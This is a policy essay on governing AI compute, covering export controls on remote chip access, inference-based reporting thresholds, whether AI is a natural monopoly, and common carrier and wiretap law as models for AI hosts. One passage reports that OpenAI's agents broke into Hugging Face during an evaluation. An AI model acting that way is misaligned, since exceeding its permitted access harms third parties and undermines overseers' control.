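For years, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that renting out computing power was not an export, which BIS confirmed in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm, is now suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access to such chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

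BIS began requiring checks on remote users in January 2026, when it agreed to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The application must also list any remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are headquartered, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must control rented access for inference as well as training.

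A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop customers from getting round the limits on chip sales by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that providers can't avoid the computing limit by dividing the work among data centres that operate as one network. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

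The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That many chips is far too few to train a frontier model quickly but enough for a lot of inference. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, they could process about 33 billion tokens a day running a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

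These controls show that a government can make chip sellers and data centre owners find out who uses their hardware. But they are a poor substitute for a safety rule because they depend on where a company has its headquarters. They may prevent a Chinese company from renting chips to translate novels, but they don't limit how many an American company can rent to commit fraud.

Congress has also considered a weaker measure aimed at the same customers. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reports could help when a provider already suspects misuse, but a provider that never investigates its customers would have nothing to report.

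### Reporting when inference passes training

Export controls limit how much computing a customer can rent at once. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suggests that cloud companies track the total computation used to run each model and tell regulators when it passes a threshold set above the amount used to train it. Regulators could then investigate whether the use was dangerous. Companies would not have to report use that the regulator had authorised or that came from a trusted party.

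Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If training took 10²⁵ FLOP, inference catches up after

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 50 trillion. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day gets there in 50 days. One that processes a billion a day would need about 137 years.

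Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, three times as many as inference. Inference therefore overtakes this part of training in total compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, counting both the text users send and the text the model writes. The size of the model hardly affects this threshold. Caputo estimated in early 2025 that leading models used around 15 trillion training tokens, so they would reach the threshold at about 45 trillion. Reinforcement learning adds to the training total and raises the threshold.

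The threshold therefore largely measures popularity. A chatbot that helps millions of people with recipes and homework will cross it within months, while a model that a small group uses only for break-ins may never come close. With this larger model, the 50-million-token agent task from the earlier example would take 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the reporting threshold. Caputo warns that dangerous uses may not need enough computation to stand out from safe ones.

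Popularity matters for some risks. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million answers, a service that gives a billion answers a day will give dangerous advice a thousand times a day. A regulator might reasonably want to know which models have reached that scale, but it could learn this more easily from the number of users, which the host already knows, than from a comparison with training compute.

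Compute providers would also struggle to do the counting. They don't normally know which model a customer is running or how much computation its training took. If a lab serves one model through several clouds, each provider sees only part of the total. A rule of this kind fits hosts better because they already count tokens for billing, though someone would still have to add up their totals.

The exemption for trusted parties could also keep serious failures out of the reports. The large labs would be obvious candidates for it because they run so much legitimate inference. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own evaluation. If the exemption had covered OpenAI, the reports would have left out the most serious known failure of 2026.

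### Thresholds for a customer or a task

Lower thresholds would be closer to the amount of compute a harmful use needs. A regulator could require checks when a single customer uses more than 10²¹ FLOP in a day, which is five billion tokens with the same model. Someone could still run almost 100 of the long agent tasks every day without reaching that threshold, while an application company with many ordinary users could cross it daily. A threshold for each customer works only if the host knows whether an account belongs to one person or to a business with a million users.

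A threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP per task would catch an agent that worked as long as the one in the example. Like a spending limit, it would also stop long harmless work and become less effective over time. Usually only the deployer knows where one task ends and the next begins, and a user who knew the threshold could stay under it by splitting the work into smaller tasks.

These thresholds make more sense as a reason to ask questions than to refuse service. A host that notices a sudden increase in use could ask what the customer is doing and look more closely if the answer makes no sense. It should have further evidence before reporting the customer to the government, since heavy use alone is often innocent.

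Compute providers may be well placed to notice when a customer runs inference on thousands of chips but exchanges little data with the outside world. Such a customer probably isn't serving the public. It might be running agents for its own staff, testing a model or producing data to train the next one. Labs had fewer safeguards for this kind of internal use, so a regulator might want to know when it reaches a very large scale. A drug company screening molecules could produce a similar pattern, so the provider would still need the customer to explain it.

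### Few providers, many ways around them

Regulating compute providers makes enforcement easier mainly because few companies can supply computing on the largest scale. Data centres full of AI chips cost billions of dollars, and Heim and colleagues note that the industry has consolidated because large operators have lower costs. A regulator could supervise the main suppliers of frontier labs with a fairly small staff. People who want to regulate clouds as utilities also worry about this concentration, but because of market power.

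The labs also use suppliers besides the three biggest clouds. Anthropic signed a $45 billion agreement in August 2026 with Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, and later discussed a second of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. It has also agreed to lease $11.6 billion of capacity from Akamai for work on ordinary processors, as DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* reports. Contracts this large are hard to hide from a regulator, but no single supplier can measure all of Anthropic's computing, so the regulator would need comparable reports from each.

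Inference for a single user can run on much less hardware. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights, which take up a terabyte when stored at one byte each. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so it can hold the model with a little memory left for running it. Such a server has about 1 per cent of the processing power at which the November export rule begins to apply, and many small companies rent out servers like it.

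Inference is also easier to split among providers than training. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, so spreading the run among distant providers slows it down, although methods for doing this are improving. A thousand separate attempts to break into a program need no such exchange, so an attacker could run 100 attempts with each of ten providers and keep whichever succeeded. Each provider would see a small, unremarkable job.

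Banks have a similar problem with "structuring", in which a customer splits a large payment into smaller ones to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues want providers to standardise and combine their reports so that developers can't evade the rules this way. This should work reasonably well against a company that rents tens of thousands of chips under its own name. It would do much less against someone who opened ten small accounts under false identities, unless every provider checked every small customer. Those checks would burden millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and some criminals would still avoid them by renting from providers in countries with weaker rules.

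A company can also buy its own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to companies that supply large-scale computing to themselves, so that a lab couldn't avoid the rules by classing its data centre as internal. The operator would then have to report on itself, and the regulator would lose the independent source of information that made compute providers useful.

Someone who runs GPT-OSS at home has no compute provider. Nobody else has billing records that show how long the model ran, or a way to stop it. A shop that sold the user the computer would have had no way to know that it would run a language model or what the user would ask.

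## Whether AI is a natural monopoly, and how inference costs change the answer

Few companies can rent out tens of thousands of chips, and few can train a frontier model. One possible explanation is that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Competition in such a market tends to be wasteful and short-lived, so governments have often let one firm win and then regulated it. Whether AI is a natural monopoly depends on how a firm's costs divide between those it pays once and those that rise with every customer, so growing inference costs could change the answer.

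### Cost, concentration and network effects

Let C(Q) be what it costs one firm to produce the quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of splitting the output, Q = Q1 + Q2, between two firms. Economists call such a cost function subadditive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste. If someone built it anyway, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of the building.

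The number of firms in a market doesn't show whether it is a natural monopoly. A market may have few firms because they merged, because they shut out their rivals or because one of them started early. A natural monopoly can also have several firms for years while they compete to survive.

Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, whatever it costs to supply. McNish (2026), in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, treats them as economies of scale on the demand side, and points out that customers can cancel them by using several suppliers at once. Drivers and riders who have both Uber and Lyft on their phones are in effect using one network. Developers can similarly use several AI models through a gateway like Vercel's.

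### What a second firm would duplicate

The simplest cost function with this property is

C(Q) = F + cQ,

where F is a fixed cost, such as training a model, and c is the cost of each unit of output. One firm pays F + cQ to serve the market. Two firms pay 2F + cQ between them, however they divide the customers. The second firm therefore adds F to the total, which is a share F ÷ (F + cQ) of what a single firm would have spent.

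Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025 give F = $4.1 billion and running costs of $2.7 billion. The table compares 2025 with two hypothetical years and with the first half of 2026, for which the split between F and running costs is known only within a range.

| Case | Fixed cost | Running cost | Share a second firm duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
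| Running costs rise tenfold | $4.1 billion | $27 billion | 13% |
| Both rise tenfold | $41 billion | $27 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $6 billion | At most $3 billion | At least 67% |

One firm is cheaper in every row, because F is never zero. But this matters much less when the second firm duplicates only 13 per cent, because competition could easily benefit customers by more than that through lower prices or better models. At 60 per cent, competition would have to achieve a lot more to justify the duplication.

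At Anthropic, research spending has so far grown faster than the cost of serving customers. This is the opposite of the shift people expect when they say that inference will make AI more competitive, though their arithmetic about the tenfold rise in running costs is correct.

The example treats all training spending as a fixed cost, which makes the case for natural monopoly look stronger than it is. The $4.1 billion includes a lot of research. A firm that expected only half the customers would probably do less of it, and two labs running different experiments may learn more than one lab would. The spending also recurs, because a lab has to keep training new models to keep its customers.

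Rising marginal costs can end a natural monopoly altogether. Suppose each extra unit costs more than the one before, so that

C(Q) = F + cQ + dQ².

Two firms minimize their combined cost by splitting the output equally, which brings the total to 2F + cQ + dQ²/2. One firm is cheaper only while dQ², the cost of straining its capacity, is less than 2F. With F at $4.1 billion, two firms become cheaper once that cost passes $8.2 billion.

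Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that once the ping-pong factory is full, a second firm may be able to build another more cheaply than the first firm could. This is less likely for a closed model, because the lab can copy the weights to a new data centre, or have AWS serve them, without retraining, while a rival would first have to train its own model.

Rising costs favour a second firm only when they come from the size of the first firm, for example because its managers can't plan new sites quickly enough. Anthropic bought expensive short-term computing in 2026. If chips were scarce everywhere, dividing its customers between two labs would not have made chips any cheaper, because the two labs together would have needed just as many.

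### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies. One reason is that training a model costs far more than answering a question with it, so the average cost of an answer falls as the model answers more of them. Another is that the first application on the market learns from its customers before any rival has customers, improves, and then attracts more. Narechania conceded that software is cheap to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, so duplicating it wastes less. That point holds less well for frontier models now that one lab spends billions of dollars a year on research and training.

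In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) add economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together. A lab can use one model to edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code, and adapting it to a new use costs far less than training it. A firm selling only one of those services would still need a model.

They also describe fierce competition. When they first circulated the paper, in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs.

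Low prices are weaker evidence against natural monopoly than they seem, because the owners of the two ping-pong factories would also sell at running cost until one gave up. Successful entry by new firms is better evidence. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, although few founders can spend as much as Elon Musk.

A newer theoretical paper, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), revives the argument about data. In its model, the market tips towards one firm when use of a product improves its quality strongly enough, roughly speaking, relative to how quickly the resulting data loses its value. The paper argues that training on human feedback and on data made by other models pushes the industry past that point. Whether this is true of the actual industry depends on how strong the feedback is.

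### Fast followers, practice and innovation

Goldstein and Salib reply that the leader's advantage doesn't last. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million and published it in late 2024. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

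They give two reasons to expect more of this. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with training compute, so a company that spends much less can still get fairly close to the frontier. They compare AI to a railway age in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A rival could wait a few years, build its line for a fraction of the price and compete.

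If that rate is applied to the 2025 figures, a follower who waited a year could match Anthropic's models for about $1.4 billion instead of $4.1 billion, duplicating 21 per cent of the leader's costs instead of 60 per cent. But one firm would still be cheaper than two, and Goldstein and Salib admit that the rival's track would in some sense be a waste. They make a stronger case that the waste is small than that AI isn't a natural monopoly.

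It also assumes that customers will accept last year's model, and many won't. Anthropic took most of the spending on Vercel's gateway, even though cheaper models were available there. Goldstein and Salib argue separately that models differ in ways customers care about, such as Claude's manner or its skill at coding, so no single firm can serve everyone. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument about followers, because if customers will pay extra for Claude's particular strengths, a cheap model of similar general ability puts less pressure on its price.

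Goldstein and Salib also compare fixed costs with the size of the market. They use a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion a year for running ChatGPT, against revenue of more than $10 billion. On those figures, a second firm would duplicate only 17 per cent of costs. This is lower than the 60 per cent for Anthropic largely because they count one training run as the fixed cost, while Epoch AI counts all the computing for research and training. The higher figure seems fairer for a lab at the frontier, which has to pay for the research, though the lower one is closer for a follower that copies published methods.

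Goldstein and Salib respond to the data loop by arguing that labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on practice problems that engineers build. They think user data is nearly irrelevant to this, and that too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter people. Cursor's training of Composer 2 on scored coding attempts fits their account.

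This seems right for code and mathematics, but less certain for work that only a person can judge. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an AI electrician might have to learn by watching and directing people. A lab can also train its next model on the current model's own attempts at tasks, which doesn't require users. The inference that produces those attempts is then part of the next model's fixed cost, so a rise in total inference doesn't necessarily make a second firm less wasteful.

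Goldstein and Salib's last argument is about what governments should do if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly after all. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, on how competition affects innovation. Companies innovate most when they have enough rivals to worry about but can still profit from a success. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may be near that point, with about four firms at the frontier and others catching up within months. They would have governments do nothing for now, since regulating one firm's prices and quality like a utility's would require officials to decide what a good model is while leading researchers still disagree about how to build one.

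### Whether running models has economies of scale

A large host can run a model more cheaply than a small one, mainly because of batching. To produce a token, the chips read the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. If many requests arrive together, the host can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Participants in the debate have so far treated inference as a cost that rises in step with output, which leaves out this saving.

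If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, stored at one byte each, a server with eight H200 chips needs about 2.6 milliseconds to read the weights but only about 0.025 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. The server can therefore produce a token for each of about 100 users in little more time than it needs for one. The actual number of users varies because each conversation also takes up its own memory.

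Beyond that point, adding users saves little more, because the chips are already busy with arithmetic. At a tenth of its peak speed, such a server produces about 350 million tokens a day, so a service that handles a trillion tokens a day would need nearly 3,000 servers. A host a hundredth of that size could fill its servers almost as well. Batching therefore puts a host with one server and a few customers at a disadvantage, but it does little to give one company the whole market. Larger models spread over many servers need more traffic to reach the point where savings level off, but they eventually reach it too.

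Hosts also save money by keeping their chips busy. If a chip costs $2 an hour whether or not it is in use, each useful hour costs $2.50 when the chip is busy 80 per cent of the time and $5 when it is busy 40 per cent of the time. A host with more customers has steadier demand, so it needs proportionally less spare capacity. If customers' needs vary independently, a host that keeps 20 per cent spare capacity for 100 customers needs only 2 per cent for 10,000 and 0.2 per cent for a million. Nearly all of the saving comes well before the host has a million customers.

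Customers tend to be busy during the same working hours, which leaves every company that hosts models with idle chips at night. A lab can use them for research, and a cloud company can rent them to someone else. A company like Fireworks, which mostly runs other people's models, has fewer uses for them. This advantage comes from combining several kinds of work, which a medium-sized lab can also do.

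Once a lab signs a long contract for data centres, the cost is fixed in the ordinary sense that it doesn't fall if customers leave. But it isn't the kind of fixed cost that creates a natural monopoly, because two firms that each expected half the customers could each sign for half the capacity, while each would still need a whole model.

The contracts can still protect a large firm from competition. A newcomer has to persuade lenders that it will find enough customers to pay for years of capacity. An established lab that has already paid for its chips can also cut its prices for a while, since serving another customer costs it little more than electricity. Both make entry harder, even if two firms could eventually run the data centres as cheaply as one.

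Together these economies favour fairly large hosts over very small ones, but leave room for many large hosts. Any natural monopoly in AI is more likely to be in the weights than in the servers that run them. McNish argues that regulators should look for natural monopoly in a particular asset or service rather than a whole company. Cloud resale and open-weight hosting show that one company can own the weights and another the servers. Where the weights are open, ten hosts can run the same model without each paying to train it.

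### Whether power is moving from models to chips and clouds

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so their conclusion offers no reassurance about compute providers. They agree that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and say that a monopolist there could capture the gains from AI even if the labs compete.

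In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) start with the market for AI chips, where estimates of Nvidia's share then ran from 80 to 95 per cent. TSMC made most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplied the machines needed to print them. In cloud computing, AWS had more than 30 per cent of the market and Microsoft close to 20. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a single answer costs little, but answering millions of questions takes a large investment, so even an application company with its own open model may end up depending on a big cloud provider.

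Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud provider. Providers have charged them to take their data out, and customers' staff know one system better than the others. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses that would not move even for a 20 per cent discount. This market power comes from switching costs, so two providers could each overcharge such customers even if neither was cheaper to run than a smaller rival.

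Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, are less worried. They agree that a few companies have a very strong position in AI computing and that one dominates chip design, but they see serious challengers and would let competition play out. Amazon, Microsoft and the Belgian and French telecoms regulators supported the project, so their finding about cloud competition deserves some caution. Still, later events fit it reasonably well. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic has signed large contracts with Nscale and Akamai.

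*The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further, predicting that AI will come to resemble an electricity grid, with several providers and near-commodity prices, and that users will capture most of the value. The comparison only partly fits, because electricity grids include a natural monopoly. Power stations can compete, but the wires to a house are the textbook example of one, because nobody wants to pay for two sets. Inference has no obvious equivalent of the wires, since a request can go to any data centre with an internet connection. This is a good reason to doubt that hosting will become a natural monopoly.

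Compute providers have probably gained bargaining power while chips have been scarce, as the rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests. High prices caused by a shortage should fall as new suppliers open data centres. Nvidia's position may last longer, since designing a chip, like training a model, is a large cost that a company can spread over every unit it sells.

However, the labs still have market power. Anthropic spent a much smaller share of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, which left a wide margin. If AI profits were shifting to chip owners, that share should have risen. The margin has to pay for research, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic is overcharging, but it would be hard to explain if models were nearly interchangeable.

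Even a lab that is not a natural monopolist can have power over the companies that build on its model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model and competes with its own customers. The company can give those customers slower service or fewer features instead of raising their prices. In the paper's model, this is profitable when the profit from users who switch to the company's own product exceeds the access fees it loses from rivals that give up or go elsewhere. For example, if slower service brought in $30 million of new profit and lost $20 million in fees, the company would have a reason to slow its rivals down.

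Growing use of inference has two opposing effects on this calculation. Poor service does more damage to a rival whose application depends heavily on fast, high-quality inference. But when access fees are larger, the supplier gives up more revenue by driving that rival away. Besanson judges the risk at Anthropic to be low for consumer products and higher for coding tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on Claude, as Windsurf's was. These ratings are comparative judgements rather than estimates from market data. The model also includes only one supplier, while businesses can choose among at least three.

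On balance, compute providers have gained power while the leading labs have kept most of theirs. Chip designers and large clouds can charge more because demand for computing has grown quickly, and the leading labs can still charge far more than it costs to run their models.

### Why a monopoly does not create a safety duty

A few companies are easier to supervise than many, whether natural monopoly, a shortage of chips or something else keeps the number small. For supervision, natural monopoly matters only as a reason to expect the number to stay small.

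Natural monopoly justifies regulating price and access, because customers have nowhere else to go and the company can overcharge them, neglect them or turn them away. Safety duties exist because the product can hurt people, whether or not the seller has competitors. Bottled water companies compete with one another, but the law still forbids them to sell contaminated water. The local water company has the same duty, and because it is a monopoly, regulators usually control its prices too.

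Narechania hopes that utility-style oversight could also deal with privacy, accuracy and bias. This is reasonable for harms to customers, since a company whose customers can't leave has less reason to treat them well. Such oversight works less well when someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital may not be a customer of the model's host, and more competition wouldn't protect it, because the attacker can choose the host with the weakest filters.

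The evidence against natural monopoly also weakens the case for relying on the leading lab to control dangerous abilities. If an open model catches up with the frontier within six months, the leading lab can't overcharge for long, but people can also soon use the open model to do the dangerous things that the lab's model refuses to do. A lasting monopoly over closed weights would be much harder to bypass, but it would also put enormous power in one company's hands, which Korinek and Vipra count among the main dangers of concentration if AI becomes able to do most human work.

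Crane (2024), in *Antitrust after the Coming Wave*, comes closest to joining the two kinds of regulation. Crane expects AI to make competition policy obsolete in much of the economy, and thinks regulators will then set an AI's objectives directly, perhaps telling it to maximise social welfare, instead of setting a firm's prices. Such a rule would govern how an AI behaves, and a good reason to impose it on a monopolist would be much the same reason to impose it on a dangerous model from a small lab. The rule would also require that trainers can give a model an objective and check that the model has adopted it.

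Goldstein and Salib want governments to regulate the risks of bioweapons, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI systems, but say that antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool. They are right about the usual remedies. Price controls would not stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, and a rule that guaranteed every customer access could make it harder for the model's host to refuse service.

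## What common carriers owe, and whether AI services resemble them

Rules requiring a business to serve everyone are much older than the economics of natural monopoly. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) traces them back at least to the Roman Empire. Their best-known form is the law of common carriers, which several authors now want to extend to parts of the AI industry, mostly to secure fair access. But judges and legislators have also had to decide what a carrier must do about dangerous cargo and criminals' telephone calls, and those decisions bear more directly on safety.

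### What makes a common carrier

A business becomes a common carrier by holding itself out to the public, which means offering to carry for anyone who will pay. A ferry that takes any paying passenger qualifies, but a lorry that carries only its owner's furniture does not, nor does a haulier that decides customer by customer whether to deal and on what terms.

A common carrier must accept all lawful customers while it has room, charge them reasonable prices and avoid unjust discrimination among them. Only unjust discrimination is forbidden, so a railway can charge more for a heavier load, but it can't charge one farmer more than another for the same load over the same distance.

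Congress wrote these obligations into the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, after American railways had given their largest customers secret discounts. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) mentions rebates of up to 50 per cent for companies such as Standard Oil, while farmers and small businesses paid full price. The Act required fair and open prices, and it restricted practices such as charging more for a short journey than for a long one. Congress copied much of it into the Communications Act of 1934, which covers telephone companies.

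The duty to serve has practical limits. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), an American railway can adapt how it fulfils a request, as long as it doesn't flatly deny service without good cause. It can't arbitrarily refuse to carry certain goods.

A common carrier doesn't have to be a monopoly. Innkeepers, who had a similar duty, had to take in any traveller who could pay if they had a free room, even if the town had many other inns. Congress regulated trucking companies as common carriers from 1935, although they had plenty of competitors. The law once treated wharves and the blacksmiths who shod horses in similar ways, according to *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026). One explanation is that a business with many competitors can still have an effective monopoly over a particular customer at the point of sale, such as a rider whose horse has just lost a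 shoe and who can't shop around for a blacksmith.

The evidence against natural monopoly in AI therefore doesn't rule out a duty to serve. A start-up that has built its product around one model may have as little choice as the rider, at least for the weeks it needs to switch.

### Responsibility for messages and goods

A business that can't choose its customers can reasonably argue that it shouldn't be held responsible for everything they do. American courts largely accept this argument for companies that carry messages. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, a telegraph company that transmits a libel is liable only if the sender had no right to send it and the employee who transmitted it knew this or had reason to know. The company doesn't write or select the messages, and checking each one would make its service much slower and more intrusive.

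Carriers of goods have a much stricter duty, but it protects the owner of the cargo. At common law, a carrier that loses or damages goods must pay for them even if it was careful. The traditional exceptions include acts of God, attacks by the public enemy (in effect, a hostile state) and faults in the goods. Lord Holt, an English judge, justified the rule in 1703 by saying that the owner can't see what happens on the road, so a carrier could otherwise conspire with thieves.

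A carrier that is strictly liable to the owner of its cargo may not be strictly liable to other people. If a tank car of chlorine derails beside a town, the chemical company can usually recover the value of the chlorine without proving that the railway was careless. Townspeople who breathe the gas may have to prove carelessness, because the Restatement exempts common carriers from strict liability for dangerous activities that they have a public duty to perform. Some courts have held carriers strictly liable anyway, but the exemption makes sense because it would be harsh to force a railway to carry chlorine and then make it pay for every accident it could not have prevented.

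Model weights are the closest thing in AI to a carrier's cargo. A lab that puts its model on a cloud company's machines can't watch the data centre, just as Lord Holt's merchant couldn't watch the road. This is a reasonable argument for making compute providers strictly liable for stolen weights. The old exception for public enemies has a counterpart in state-backed hackers, because ordinary precautions probably can't stop them, although such precautions can stop opportunistic thieves. The argument doesn't support holding a compute provider responsible for what a customer's model tells people.

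Booksellers fall somewhere between a telegraph company and an author, because they choose their stock but can't read every page of it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, recounts *Smith v. California* (1959), in which Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Supreme Court struck down the city's ordinance because a seller responsible for the contents of every book would stock fewer lawful books. A model host similarly chooses which models to offer but can't foresee every answer. The case suggests that a host's liability should depend on what it knew or had reason to know.

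Protecting a service from liability only if it is passive can discourage it from moderating. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because Prodigy moderated them. A service that did not moderate would have faced less legal risk. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which lets a website remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided, so it is doubtful whether it covers an answer that a model composed. If lawmakers gave model hosts a carrier's protection only if they did not interfere with requests, they would repeat the Prodigy mistake by discouraging hosts from filtering.

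### Railways and toxic gases

In 2011 James Riffin and Eric Strohmeyer applied to run a railway on about 800 feet of industrial track in New Jersey. They were willing to carry anything except "toxic inhalation hazards", substances such as chlorine that are poisonous to breathe. They argued that insuring such cargo would cost too much, and the owner of the track was worried about its own liability. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, rejected the application.

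Judge Rogers (2013), writing for a federal appeals court in *Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board*, upheld the rejection. The statute requires a railway to provide service "on reasonable request", so the question was whether a request to carry poison gas is reasonable. The Board said it is if the appropriate agencies have issued comprehensive safety regulations, and several had. Rogers accepted that such regulations help make the shipments safe, and that the Board could therefore presume requests to carry them to be reasonable.

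Riffin replied that carriers at common law could choose which goods to carry. Rogers found that the statute had created obligations beyond the common law. The price of insurance didn't matter either, because a railway can't make its legal duties depend on whether it thinks they are "worth it". The Board also feared that if every new railway could choose its cargo, the national network would develop gaps. In December 2013 the same court again upheld the Board, which had denied a fast-track procedure to applicants who wanted to exclude toxic cargo (D.C. Circuit, 2013).

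In an earlier dispute, the Board ruled in 2009 that Union Pacific's duty as a common carrier required it to carry chlorine through cities, even though the customers could have bought chlorine from closer suppliers. The Board reasoned that a railway that could refuse would be substituting its own judgement about safety for the agencies'.

*Riffin* is a somewhat weaker precedent than it was. Rogers asked only whether the Board's reading of the statute was permissible, because courts then deferred to agencies on ambiguous laws under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but said that doing so did not in itself undo earlier decisions. The rule about dangerous cargo also has older support. Another appeals court upheld a duty to carry spent nuclear fuel in 1979, five years before *Chevron*.

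Under *Riffin*, the power to refuse dangerous cargo passes from the carrier to regulators, but only once they have written rules for moving it. This condition counts against the argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that an embedded AI supplier can't keep discretion over lawful users. No agency has written rules for AI-assisted security research as detailed as those for moving chlorine. Until one does, the precedent gives little support to a law forcing a host to answer requests it considers dangerous.

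Even with such rules, AI would be harder to fit into this scheme. Federal rules require a shipper to declare hazardous cargo and put warning signs on the tank car, so the railway knows what it is carrying. A request to find flaws in a program has no such label, and a defender and an attacker may use the same words. The Board's concern about gaps is also weaker for AI, because a refused customer can usually send the same request to another host, while a factory beside one railway line may have no other way to receive chlorine by rail.

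The railways dislike their duty partly because of its cost. In *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?*, the Association of American Railroads objects that carriers must charge "reasonable" rates, and that the regulator's methods of judging those rates don't account for the full costs of hazardous cargo. It argues that higher rates would lead shippers to make more rational decisions about what to produce and where to send it. The association represents the companies that would collect those higher rates, but its argument is sound. If a host had to accept customers who needed close supervision, it should be able to charge them for it. Otherwise its ordinary customers would pay, or it would supervise badly.

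### Telephone companies and wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 imposes a different safety duty by requiring telephone companies to build networks that can be wiretapped. Congress worried that digital equipment would otherwise make wiretaps impossible.

Police must first persuade a judge that they have grounds to listen to a particular person. Once the judge issues an order, an employee of the telephone company activates the tap. The equipment has to pick out that customer's calls, deliver them to the police and keep everyone else's calls private. The company does not decide who is suspicious and need not listen to any calls. A separate federal law forbids telephone companies to monitor calls at random, except for quality checks.

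Congress limited the duty in other ways. The police can't dictate how a company designs its equipment. A company has to decrypt a customer's call only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

In early 2024, Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, published *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* in the *Network Law Review*. The essay concludes that carriers' cooperation with law enforcement works even when many carriers compete. The three largest American mobile operators together receive thousands of law enforcement requests a day and have set up special centres to answer them. Smaller operators receive requests too. On this evidence, a government doesn't need a monopoly to get reliable cooperation, although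 it does need to spend money on staff and technology.

The system has also created a target. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several American telephone companies and, according to the FBI, copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. A system for reading suspects' requests to an AI model would be at least as attractive to hackers, since people give models their unpublished research and their companies' secrets.

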